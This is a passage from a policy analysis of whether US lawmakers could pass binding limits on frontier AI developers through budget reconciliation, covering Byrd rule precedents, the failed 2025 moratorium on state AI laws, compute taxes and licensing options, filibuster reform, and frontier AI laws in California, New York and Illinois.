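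- **Funding conditions.** The same 2025 bill would have denied certain grants to cities and states that limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. She advised against that too, as Migrant Insider's *Senate Parliamentarian Strikes Key Immigration Provisions From Trump Budget Bill* recounts. The 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws also relied on a funding condition.
- **Provisions aimed at very few organizations.** In 2017 Republicans wrote conditions for denying federal money that only Planned Parenthood, a network of reproductive health clinics, would have met. MacDonough advised against singling out one organization. She later objected to a tax provision that affected only three airlines.

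One staff member told Gould that a provision aimed at three or fewer entities can't survive, and called this one of the few hard rules the staff member had found. The parliamentarian's office has never published a threshold, and drafters can try to get around one by widening the criteria. In 2025, Republicans cut off Planned Parenthood's Medicaid money for a year, using criteria that also covered at least two other providers. A measure aimed at an industry with only a few leading companies could meet the same objection.

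Exceptions in the other direction are rarer. The welfare law of 1996, often cited as proof that reconciliation can carry sweeping social policy, did carry it, but the law fits the pattern because nearly all of it changed the terms of federal spending. It ended a guarantee of cash aid to poor families that dated from 1935, replaced it with fixed grants to the states, and attached work requirements and a five-year limit.

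One part of the welfare law is an exception. To help collect child support, it required employers to report each new hire to a state directory. This was a command to private companies in a reconciliation law, but it cost them little and was tied to a program that the federal government helps fund. The provision is also a weak precedent. The Byrd rule applies only if a senator objects, and the Senate passed the final bill by 78 votes to 21. MacDonough's office has said that a past provision counts for less if nobody challenged it.

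Oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge is a harder case. Congress allowed it in the 2017 tax law, and the leases were supposed to raise about $1 billion over ten years. From the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, the parliamentarian's office had held that drilling there was an environmental dispute and did not belong in a budget bill. A new parliamentarian reversed this in 1995 without a public explanation.

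MacDonough followed the 1995 precedent in 2017, but wrote that it was "hard to imagine" reaching the same result if her office were considering the matter for the first time. Staff told Gould that the precedent carries little weight on other subjects. Drilling also differs from the minimum wage because the law let companies drill on federal land in exchange for payment and did not order them to do anything. The case shows that reconciliation can sometimes be used to pass a major policy change with a modest budget effect, but it offers little help to anyone who wants to restrict an industry.

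Judging by these cases, a party has a reasonable chance of using reconciliation to pass a policy written as a tax or a payment, but should expect to need 60 votes to impose a large new requirement on private companies. The second conclusion is more reliable than the first.

### Why the reasoning is hard to see

MacDonough usually emails her advice to Senate staff, often in a paragraph or less, and her office does not publish it. The Senate's online database of precedents, kept for its own staff, omits the private reviews in which she settles most of these disputes. Many of her emails became public only in December 2022, when the budget committee printed them in *The Congressional Budget Process* (U.S. Senate, 2022).

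The public therefore learns of most advice from the party that liked it. In May 2026 Democrats announced that they had forced Republicans "back on their heels," while Thune's office described the same advice as "technical fixes," and each side had an interest in its version. The minority's statements also tend to list the provisions that failed, since it has little reason to publicize the arguments it lost. The list of known cases therefore probably makes the rule look somewhat stricter than it is, at least for spending.

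### Overruling or replacing the parliamentarian

The majority does not have to accept the parliamentarian's advice, because the presiding officer can ignore it. After the minimum wage decision, some House Democrats asked Vice President Kamala Harris to do so, but she declined. Representative Ilhan Omar called for MacDonough's dismissal. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that neither party had ignored the parliamentarian since 1975.

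The majority leader can also replace the parliamentarian. Bob Dole brought back a former parliamentarian, Robert Dove, when Republicans took the Senate in 1995, and the reversal on Arctic drilling followed. Republican leader Trent Lott had Dove dismissed in 2001 after a dispute over his budget rulings. Replacing the parliamentarian can therefore change what the Byrd rule allows, but parties have rarely tried it, and successors have almost always come from within the office.

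Senate majorities follow the parliamentarian's advice partly because they expect to be in the minority again. A ruling that let Democrats impose a minimum wage with 51 votes would also let Republicans abolish it with 51 votes, along with many older regulations. Many senators also want to preserve the 60-vote threshold for its own sake. Leaders may find the parliamentarian useful as well, because her advice lets them drop a provision that divides their party and blame the rules.

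These rules have often lacked the votes to pass, too. In 2021 Manchin opposed both the $15 minimum wage and any attempt to overrule MacDonough, so the whole relief package might have failed if Harris had kept the wage in the bill.

This restraint may be weakening. In April 2025 Senate Republicans adopted a budget resolution that used a new and favorable method to measure the cost of extending tax cuts, without waiting for MacDonough's advice. The next month they bypassed her again, using a different fast-track procedure to revoke California's permission to set stricter car emission standards. In June she advised against some of their Medicaid cuts, and several Republicans called for her dismissal. But Thune refused to overrule her, and his party rewrote the provisions instead.

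## The 2025 attempt to pass a ban on state AI laws by reconciliation

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the reconciliation bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act's climate program. The attempt is the most direct test so far of whether Congress can pass an AI rule on a party-line vote. The sponsors wanted to prevent regulation, but a limit on AI developers passed through reconciliation would also have to satisfy the Byrd rule and find enough votes in a similarly narrow majority.

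Supporters said that a patchwork of state laws would slow American AI companies and help China. Opponents replied that Congress had no AI rules to replace the state laws. Those laws included a Colorado act against discrimination by high-risk AI systems and a California act requiring developers to disclose what data they train on. Kohler (2025) notes in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban* that New York was also close to enacting an AI safety law modeled on a bill that California's governor had vetoed. The ban would therefore have stopped the governments then most likely to limit frontier AI from doing so.

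### From a flat ban to a condition on broadband money

The House bill would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, with an exception for criminal laws. The House passed the whole bill 215 to 214, according to CIO Dive. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted no. Her no vote would have defeated the bill, though party leaders would probably have dropped the ban to keep her support.

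The Byrd rule was an obstacle to the ban in the Senate because the ban did not directly change federal spending or revenue. Such a provision can stay in a reconciliation bill if it is a "necessary term or condition" of a provision that does. House Republicans had placed the ban alongside $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems. The legal scholar Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found it absurd to call the ban a necessary condition of that spending, because the department could upgrade its computers whatever laws the states enforced.

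MacDonough, the parliamentarian, apparently never had to advise on the flat ban. On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, dropped it and instead offered a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure to states that paused their AI regulations, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025). The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which helps states extend internet service to areas that lack it. A later draft called the moratorium a "temporary pause," though it would still last ten years.

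Senate Democrats announced on June 21 that MacDonough had cleared the new version. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, called this a surprise. Her reasons are not public, but Axios reported that the provision got through because the Congressional Budget Office found small budget effects in individual parts of it, and that $25 million for AI infrastructure contracts also helped.

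### How much money the condition could reach

Cruz described the pause as a voluntary condition on $500 million of new money. But the Commerce Department had already committed BEAD's existing $42.45 billion to the states, which had not yet spent it. If the condition also applied to that money, hardly any state could afford to refuse.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, examined the text that MacDonough had cleared. One clause let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that did not comply with the pause. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argue that this plainly covered all of a state's BEAD money, old and new, because the clause amended the program's general rules for withdrawing grants. A state that took a little of the new money and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose all its BEAD funding.

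A state that refused the new money might still have been subject to the pause. If the department withdrew the state's old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and then granted the money again, the pause would be a condition of the new grant.

Split evenly among 50 states, the new money comes to $10 million each and the old money to about $850 million, though the actual shares varied widely. Nearly all the pressure on states therefore came from money that Congress had provided years earlier.

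On June 26, five days after Democrats announced the first clearance, news broke that MacDonough had told Cruz the text might violate the rule after all and should be rewritten. In a memo that day, later published as *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) set out two defects in the text.

One problem was that the bill provided $500 million but attached the pause on state AI laws to about 85 times as much money from an earlier law. It is hard to call a rule about the old grants a necessary condition of the new ones.

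The other defect was that private companies could probably enforce the pause in court. The text provided that no state receiving the money "may enforce" its AI laws, and it did not make losing the money the only penalty. If Colorado took a grant and later sued a company under the state's AI law, the company could ask the court to dismiss the case, whether or not the Commerce Department acted. Courts had read similar wording in a 1978 airline deregulation law as allowing companies to sue.

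Arnold and Bullock accept that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws can be a condition of a grant, but they argue that a company's right to block those laws in court cannot, because the company is not a party to the grant and might sue years after the state took the money. They proposed a sentence making the loss of the new money the only penalty. Without it, a state that changed its mind might not have been able to return the money and resume enforcing its laws, so the condition would have worked much like a ban for any state that had accepted the money.

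On June 27 Democrats announced MacDonough's final advice. In a release quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, they wrote that the provision could stay "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million." Cruz welcomed the advice and said "the issue is settled," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*.

A new draft that day let the department take back money only from states that had accepted some of the new $500 million. LawAI's *The AI moratorium*, a follow-up to its first commentary, concluded that those states still risked their whole BEAD grant. If so, the draft did not fully meet the condition Democrats had announced. But the Center for American Progress said in *The Senate's AI Pause* (2025) that the new draft fixed nearly every problem the center had raised about the older funds. Arnold and Bullock thought both of their objections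 were still relevant to the June 30 text. The Senate removed the provision before anyone could test those objections on the floor.

### What the narrowing did to the ban

| Version | What it asked of states | How a state could keep its AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May | Stop enforcing AI laws for ten years | It could not, apart from criminal laws |
| Senate text cleared on June 21 | The same, as a condition of broadband money | Refuse the new money, with some risk to its old grant |
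| Senate text of June 27 | The same, but only for states that took a share of the new $500 million | Refuse the new money and keep its old grant |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 29 | The same for five years, with more exemptions | Refuse the new money |

By June 27 a state could turn down its share of $500 million and keep regulating AI. LawAI expected rich states that wanted to regulate, such as California and New York, to do so. Poorer and more rural states might have accepted the money. But the sponsors wanted to end the patchwork of state laws, and developers of frontier models had most to fear from new laws in California and New York. An average payment of $10 million would hardly have swayed either state. On LawAI's reading, even a state with no plans to regulate AI had reason to be careful, since accepting $10 million would put about $850 million at risk if it ever passed a law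 regulating AI.

Democrats did not believe the offer would stay voluntary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written on social media that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws," which an optional grant program could not do. His department still had to approve each state's final broadband plan before releasing most of that state's money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argued that Lutnick could refuse to approve a plan unless the state also took the new money. Cruz's office maintained that states were free to decline, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* reports.

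Cantwell's worry was reasonable, since the department could put a lot of pressure on states whatever the text said. But a state could have gone to court to defend its right to choose, which the flat ban would have taken away. The AI provision survived the Byrd rule, but its sponsors had to give up most of its legal force.

### The compromise and its collapse

After MacDonough's final advice, the provision needed only a simple majority. If every Democrat voted to remove it, four Republicans would have to join them. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already come out against it.

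Blackburn worried about children online and about country musicians, whose voices AI tools can copy. In 2024, Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act, a law against such copying. Over the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt state laws on child safety, sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness.

The exemption covered these laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden," a phrase companies could ask courts to interpret in their favor. Cantwell said social media companies would use it against any state that sued them over harm to children, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

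Conservative activists attacked the deal too. According to The Verge, Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump, asked Steve Bannon for the first hour of his show to campaign against the provision. That morning, people on both sides had thought the matter was settled. On Monday night, June 30, Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1.

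### What the 99–1 vote measured

Blackburn and Cantwell both presented the vote as proof that hardly anyone wanted the ban. Opposition outside the Senate was broad. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states had objected, according to Inside Privacy. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed the ban, as did the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservative Republicans. City Journal, a conservative magazine that supported the ban, blamed its defeat on a popular backlash and cited a Pew poll in which most Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

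But the 99 votes to remove the ban overstate the opposition to it. Cruz voted to remove the provision after writing it and defending it for weeks. He first suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn insisted on a recorded one, Axios (2025) reports. Cruz also said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter," according to The Hill, as cited in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. One analyst says Republican leaders arranged a unanimous vote so that their members could reunite before the vote on the whole bill. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator to vote no, opposed the larger bill, so his vote is also weak evidence of support for the ban.

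The provision also seems to have come close to passing. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the ban, said afterwards that it had looked as if it might survive only hours earlier. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Brown and O'Brien (2025) note in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz blamed outside interests, including China and California's governor, but did not mention the many Republican state officials who had fought the provision.

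The number of Republicans who had openly turned against the provision is better evidence of the opposition's strength than the final count. Susan Collins of Maine helped offer the amendment to strike it. With Blackburn, Hawley and Johnson, she made four Republican opponents, exactly the number a united Democratic caucus needed for a majority. So opponents probably had the votes by Monday night, perhaps with none to spare. Once the leaders saw that they would lose, their members had nothing to gain from going on record for an unpopular provision. The final margin is also very weak evidence of how many senators would support a limit on AI developers, because some of those who voted to let states regulate AI were only defending states' rights.

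### What carries over to limits on AI developers

The 2025 provision set a condition on federal broadband funding for states and imposed no duty on any company. Congress can bargain with that money because states apply for it and depend on it, but a leading AI developer has far less need of a federal grant. MacDonough's clearance of the provision is therefore weak evidence that a reconciliation bill could include a cap on training computation or a required approval before release, because those would be orders to companies.

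The attempt does suggest an indirect route to binding limits on AI companies. By Gould's principle of symmetry, if Congress may pay states to stop regulating AI, it can probably also pay them to start, and state laws can bind companies. But states could refuse, and the June 27 advice implies that Congress would have to offer enough new money to persuade them, because it could not threaten the grants they already had. Clearance would also be uncertain, since MacDonough advised against the same bill's grant condition on immigration enforcement. She has not explained publicly why she treated the two conditions differently.

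The politics of the episode probably carry over better than the legal advice. The provision started with the support of the White House and Republican leaders in both chambers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*. It still failed, and the Senate passed the rest of the bill the same day. Blackburn voted for that bill and praised it at length in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025), where she also celebrated the removal of the AI provision. A senator can agree with her party about taxes, immigration and energy and still vote with the other party on AI.

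Contrary to the stall argument, polarization would have helped the ban's sponsors. Reconciliation works when one party is united, and Republicans were divided on AI. If they had been as united for the ban as Democrats were against it, the narrowed version would probably have become law.

The sponsors also did little to unite their party. Brett Guthrie, the House committee chairman who first proposed the ban, admitted that "we didn't socialize it throughout the Republican conference as well as we should've," according to IAPP, an association for privacy specialists. By contrast, Democrats had worked on the climate provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act for more than a year before Manchin agreed to them. Guthrie promised to keep trying, and the federal government has since moved against state AI laws in other ways.

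Republican leaders could also drop the AI provision and lose almost nothing. Democrats could not have removed climate spending from the Inflation Reduction Act without giving up most of the law. The AI provision was a small addition to a bill about tax cuts, and Republicans dropped it within hours when it threatened to hold up everything else. An AI limit attached to a large bill about something else would be just as easy to abandon. During a vote-arama, any senator can propose to strike it, and a united minority needs only a few votes from the majority to succeed.

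## Which limits on frontier AI a party-line law could carry

No known ruling covers a reconciliation provision that limits what AI developers may train or release. The 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws came closest, but its final text only offered money to states. Any forecast must therefore be inferred from how Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, and her predecessors have treated wages, drug prices, emissions and grants. The table applies those precedents to five measures that a party might try to pass with a simple majority.

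| Measure | Budget effect | Policy effect | Nearest precedent | Likely advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training above a computation threshold, or a power to order a halt | None directly, apart from fines | Forbids the largest training runs | $15 minimum wage, 2021 | Out, almost certainly |
| License before training or release | Application fees | Makes government permission a legal requirement | Minimum wage, 2021, and immigration fees, 2025 | Out, very probably |
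| Excise tax on training computation | Revenue, unless the rate stops the training | Makes large runs more expensive | Methane charge, 2022 | In at a moderate rate, doubtful at a very high one |
| Safety conditions on federal money or data-center tax benefits | Changes who gets the money | Rewards companies that meet a standard | Wage condition on clean energy credits, 2022 | In if the condition fits the benefit closely, otherwise uncertain |
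| Money for a federal evaluator | New spending | Pays for staff and tests | Environmental grants, 2022 | In, perhaps after redrafting |

### Caps, halt orders and licenses

A cap does not directly change federal spending or revenue, so it fails the Byrd rule's first test. Its sponsors could argue that the indirect effect would be huge. The largest data-center companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). A cap that left some of those data centers unused would reduce the taxes that chip makers, builders and investors pay. But the minimum wage ruling suggests that MacDonough would give little weight to such indirect effects.

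Adding fines would not help much. If developers obey the cap, the fines raise no money. If Congress expects developers to exceed the cap and pay, the fine works as a tax, and drafters would do better to write it as one.

A power to order a halt has an even weaker claim to be a budget measure. An official might never use it, so the Congressional Budget Office would have almost nothing to estimate. Under current Senate rules, the power would almost certainly need 60 votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a roadmap calling for government authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The roadmap also proposes mandatory incident reports and liability rules for harm from AI.

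The government could raise some money by charging for AI license applications, but no federal law requires a license to train or release an AI model. A reconciliation bill would have to create that requirement first, and the fee would be a by-product of it. Sponsors might cite the 1993 reconciliation law that let the Federal Communications Commission auction radio licenses as a precedent. But that law only changed how the government handed out licenses, which broadcasters had already needed for decades.

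A cleverer draft would combine the license with a cap. Congress could auction a fixed amount of training computation each year, say 10^28 operations. The sale might raise billions of dollars, but the industry as a whole could not exceed that total by paying more, because each permit one company bought would leave fewer for the rest. The carbon cap proposed in 2009 would have limited the industries it covered in the same way.

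An auction probably has a better chance than a plain cap because the government would collect the money directly, but its chances still look worse than even. Its limit on the total would be an order to companies, and Gould thinks a legal cap on methane would have failed in 2022. Nobody has tested the design, because the Senate ruled out reconciliation for the carbon cap.

### A tax on training computation

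An excise tax is a tax on a particular product or activity, such as gasoline. Congress could impose one on AI training runs, based on the number of computing operations each run uses.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5×10^26 operations, and the tax is $100,000 for every 10^24 operations. The run contains 500 such units, so the developer owes $50 million. A large developer would pay that and go ahead with the run. At $20 million per unit, the same run owes $10 billion, and the developer may well cancel it, in which case the tax raises nothing.

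Suppose five developers each plan a run of that size. The lower rate raises $250 million and stops nobody. The higher rate raises nothing if all five cancel, but $10 billion if just one goes ahead. The official revenue estimate would therefore depend heavily on a guess about a few companies' plans.

The tax collects money only on training runs that go ahead. Its sponsors would want developers to stop training, but to satisfy the Byrd rule they would also want a forecast that developers will keep training and paying. If little revenue were forecast, opponents could argue that the money was incidental to a ban. Gould raised the same worry about very high taxes in general.

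The Finance Committee staff's proposal, published in August 2026, avoids this problem because it aims to raise money. It would tax data-center operators' gross receipts, meaning their income before expenses, at a "low single-digit rate." The staff say the tax would not end data-center construction, and they want the revenue to help cover the costs that data centers and AI impose on communities and workers. The tax would apply to data centers generally, whether or not they were used to train frontier models.

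Some of its details would still matter for a tax on training. A company that trains a model in its own data center makes no sale, so there are no receipts to tax. For the largest operators, the staff would calculate a minimum figure from the costs of equipment, wages and electricity, plus a profit margin. A tax per operation would not need a price, but the government would have to count operations, and developers might split a run into parts or move it abroad. The staff say foreign data centers need more thought.

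To collect a tax per operation, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would need to know the size of each large run. A requirement to report it would probably survive the Byrd rule as part of the terms on which the government collects the tax. These reports may be the most useful thing a modest tax could add for safety, although confidentiality rules for tax records would restrict who outside the IRS could see them.

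Drafters could also copy the methane charge, which exempted facilities that complied with separate regulations. A computation tax might exempt models that had passed a federal safety evaluation, which would give developers a strong reason to submit to one. Such an exemption is riskier than a plain tax. In 2025, two provisions exempting religious institutions from a tax on university endowments violated the Byrd rule, according to Thomson Reuters' *Revenge Tax Dropped from Budget Bill as Senate Byrd Bath Continues*. The methane exemption also relied on regulations that the government could already issue under the Clean Air Act, but frontier AI has no equivalent law.

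A tax on only the largest training runs might apply to three or fewer companies, and critics could object that it singles them out. A lower threshold would avoid that objection but would also tax developers whose models raise no concerns.

### Conditions on public money, and money for an evaluator

Congress already gives data centers valuable tax benefits, including 100 percent bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it rather than over several years. The Finance Committee staff would end bonus depreciation for new data centers. A party that cared more about safety could instead reserve it for operators that serve only developers who meet a testing standard.

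The benefit is smaller than it sounds, because it mostly changes when a company pays its taxes. On $10 billion of equipment at a 21 percent tax rate, an immediate deduction saves $2.1 billion, while spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves the same total at $420 million a year. If the company values money at 8 percent a year, the delay costs it about $290 million, or 3 percent of the purchase price. Actual depreciation schedules are more complicated. A developer in a hurry might give up that benefit to avoid a demanding safety test.

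The Inflation Reduction Act's wage condition is an encouraging precedent, but it applied to the workers who built the subsidized project. A rule about AI models would govern what a data center's customers do after it opens, because many developers rent their computing power. MacDonough might find that connection too loose. Weil made a similar objection to the 2025 ban on state AI laws, which had little to do with the computer upgrades it accompanied.

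Under the test that Arnold and Bullock applied to the $500 million condition, a company's promise to meet a safety standard could count as a term of the benefit, but a right for outsiders to sue the company over a dangerous model probably could not, because the outsiders are not parties to the bargain. The safest draft would make loss of the benefit the only penalty.

Conditions on the government's own purchases of AI would be harder to include. Agencies mostly buy software with money that Congress approves each year, and reconciliation instructions do not cover that money.

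Funding an evaluator is the easiest of the five. Reconciliation can provide a fixed sum in advance, as the Inflation Reduction Act did for many grant programs, though it can't set an agency's yearly budget. The money could pay for specialists, computing power and tests of dangerous capabilities. The text would have to come from a committee with authority over the agency, a requirement that parts of the 2026 immigration enforcement bill didn't meet.

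The evaluator would depend on developers' cooperation. A provision requiring developers to hand over models before release would be a command to private companies, and a power to block the release would be a license requirement. Either provision would probably be removed from the bill, leaving the evaluator's funding in place.

So none of the measures most likely to pass is a binding limit. A developer can pay the tax, give up the tax benefit or decline to work with the evaluator, and still train and release the model legally.

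### Ending or narrowing the filibuster

A majority that wants a binding limit could instead change the Senate's rules. Ending debate on a formal rule change takes a two-thirds vote, or 67 senators if all vote, so majorities have used the nuclear option to change how the Senate interprets a rule.

The majority leader lets a cloture vote fail with, say, 56 senators in favor, and then claims that a simple majority is enough. The presiding officer rejects the claim under the existing rule. The leader appeals, and the Senate decides the appeal by simple majority. If the appeal succeeds, the new interpretation stands until another majority changes it.

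From January 2027, Democrats could lose five of their 56 votes and still change the filibuster. A sixth defection would produce a tie, which Vice President JD Vance could break against them. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) describes a caucus with supporters and opponents of change.

After winning re-election as leader, Schumer said only that the filibuster was "something we are going to discuss at great length in our caucus" (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*). His challenger, Chris Van Hollen, called the rule "anti-democratic" and lost by a reported 38 votes to 12. Senators had other reasons to prefer one candidate or the other, so the vote doesn't measure support for the filibuster. Even Van Hollen wanted to look for four Republican votes first.

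Republican leaders faced the same choice when Trump demanded that they end the filibuster to pass the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote. John Thune said in March 2026 that "the votes aren't there" to end the filibuster (CBS News, *Thune stands firm on SAVE America Act as Trump threatens legislative blockade*, 2026). When the White House press secretary said in July that Trump's patience was running out, Thune answered that she or somebody else "ought to get on the phone and get the votes" (Alic and Lim, *Thune retorts after White House says Trump patience is dwindling*, 2026).

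Republicans had also looked for a way to pass the elections bill through reconciliation. Thune said they had tried to "thread the needle" but kept coming "back to the same place." Like a limit on AI developers, a proof-of-citizenship rule regulates conduct and has little direct effect on the budget. Republicans had a strong motive to get around that problem, but by March they had not found a way.

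Senators have proposed narrower changes, too:

- **An exception for one subject.** In January 2022 Schumer proposed letting a simple majority pass voting rights bills once opponents had finished speaking. The change got 48 votes and failed because Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, who have both since left the Senate, voted with Republicans. A majority could write a similar exception for AI.
- **A talking filibuster.** Opponents would have to hold the floor and speak, and the majority would wait them out. CBS News notes that this could occupy the Senate for weeks. The majority would also have to stay united to defeat hostile amendments.
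- **A bipartisan package.** Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, proposed rules in October 2026 that would keep the 60-vote threshold but let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. Mesa reports that the package needs 67 votes. It would not help a party-line law, though it might help an AI bill with a few Republican supporters.

None of these changes would remove Trump's veto, which he keeps until January 2029. To override it, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and, if they held the 259 House seats that Lau and colleagues count, about 31 Republican representatives. A party-line limit on AI that Trump opposes has no realistic chance of becoming law before 2029, with or without the filibuster. Mesa expects the question to wait for the 2028 election for much the same reason.

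### What three Democratic states enacted

States offer a more immediate route. A state law can bind a company directly, and most state legislatures pass ordinary bills by simple majority. Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed laws on frontier AI, so they could have passed them without Republican votes.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. According to the official digest on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), developers must also report serious safety incidents and send the state summaries of risks from their internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030,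 but legislators removed that requirement.

New York went further at first. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) describes the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Developers did not need advance approval, and the state would have had to prove a violation afterwards. But the ban was a binding limit on release, because it imposed a legal duty that developers could not pay to avoid.

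It never took effect. In March 2026, Hochul signed amendments she had negotiated with legislators. The amendments removed the ban on release and the annual audits, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

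From January 2027, developers in New York will have to publish a report with each new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the report must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

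Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers must report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some duties begin in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

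The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a developer could keep every commitment in its framework and still release something risky. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, quotes him calling for outsiders to judge when a model is ready for release.

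None of the three laws currently caps training or requires approval before release. They require developers to publish their plans, report incidents and, in Illinois, hire an auditor.

### Whether the state laws were party-line laws

The votes on frontier AI bills in Illinois and New York clearly did not follow party lines. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (110 to 0 and 52 to 5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). The New York Senate passed the original RAISE Act almost unanimously in June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. It approved the weaker version by 58 to 1, if the count in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) is right.

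California is less clear. The state Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, with all ten Republican senators in favor, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025). In September the Assembly passed the final text by 59 to 7 and the Senate accepted it by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Democrats held 60 Assembly seats and 30 Senate seats, so they could have supplied every yes vote in both chambers. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the vote bipartisan. At most seven of the 20 Assembly Republicans voted no, so the opposition was mild even if no Republican voted yes.

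AI companies helped keep the Illinois bill mild. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, though TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. Disclosure rules cost large developers little, but a cap on training would probably meet far more resistance.

New York's case is harder to blame on polarization. The legislature passed a limit on release with votes from both parties, and the Democratic governor then negotiated its removal, even though her party controlled the state. California's Democratic governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. In both states, the limit failed for reasons other than united Republican opposition.

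More states could now try, because Democrats won full control of six additional state governments in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. But one state's limit on release would have less national effect than a disclosure rule, because everyone can read a safety report once a company publishes it. A company that can't release a model in Illinois could still sell it elsewhere, unless losing the Illinois market made the model unprofitable. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the US AI market, so they have considerable influence if they act together. A state that tried to cap training in another state would face harder legal questions than one that regulated sales at home.

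### Federal moves against state AI laws since July 2025

Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws tried again in late 2025, through the annual defense bill, and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order that told several agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the order would put pressure on states. The Justice Department and other agencies could challenge the laws. The Commerce Department would also restrict some broadband money for states that had them, and other agencies would look for grants to withhold.

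The broadband restriction revived the pressure senators had fought over in June 2025. MacDonough's advice about the $500 million covers only what the Senate may put in a reconciliation bill, so it does not bind the Commerce Department. The courts would have to decide whether the department may add the condition on its own.

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out that an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also attacked the order. Illinois still enacted its audit requirement seven months after the order.

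The main frontier AI bill in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Politico reported in November 2026 that Trahan was rewriting it so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Her bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

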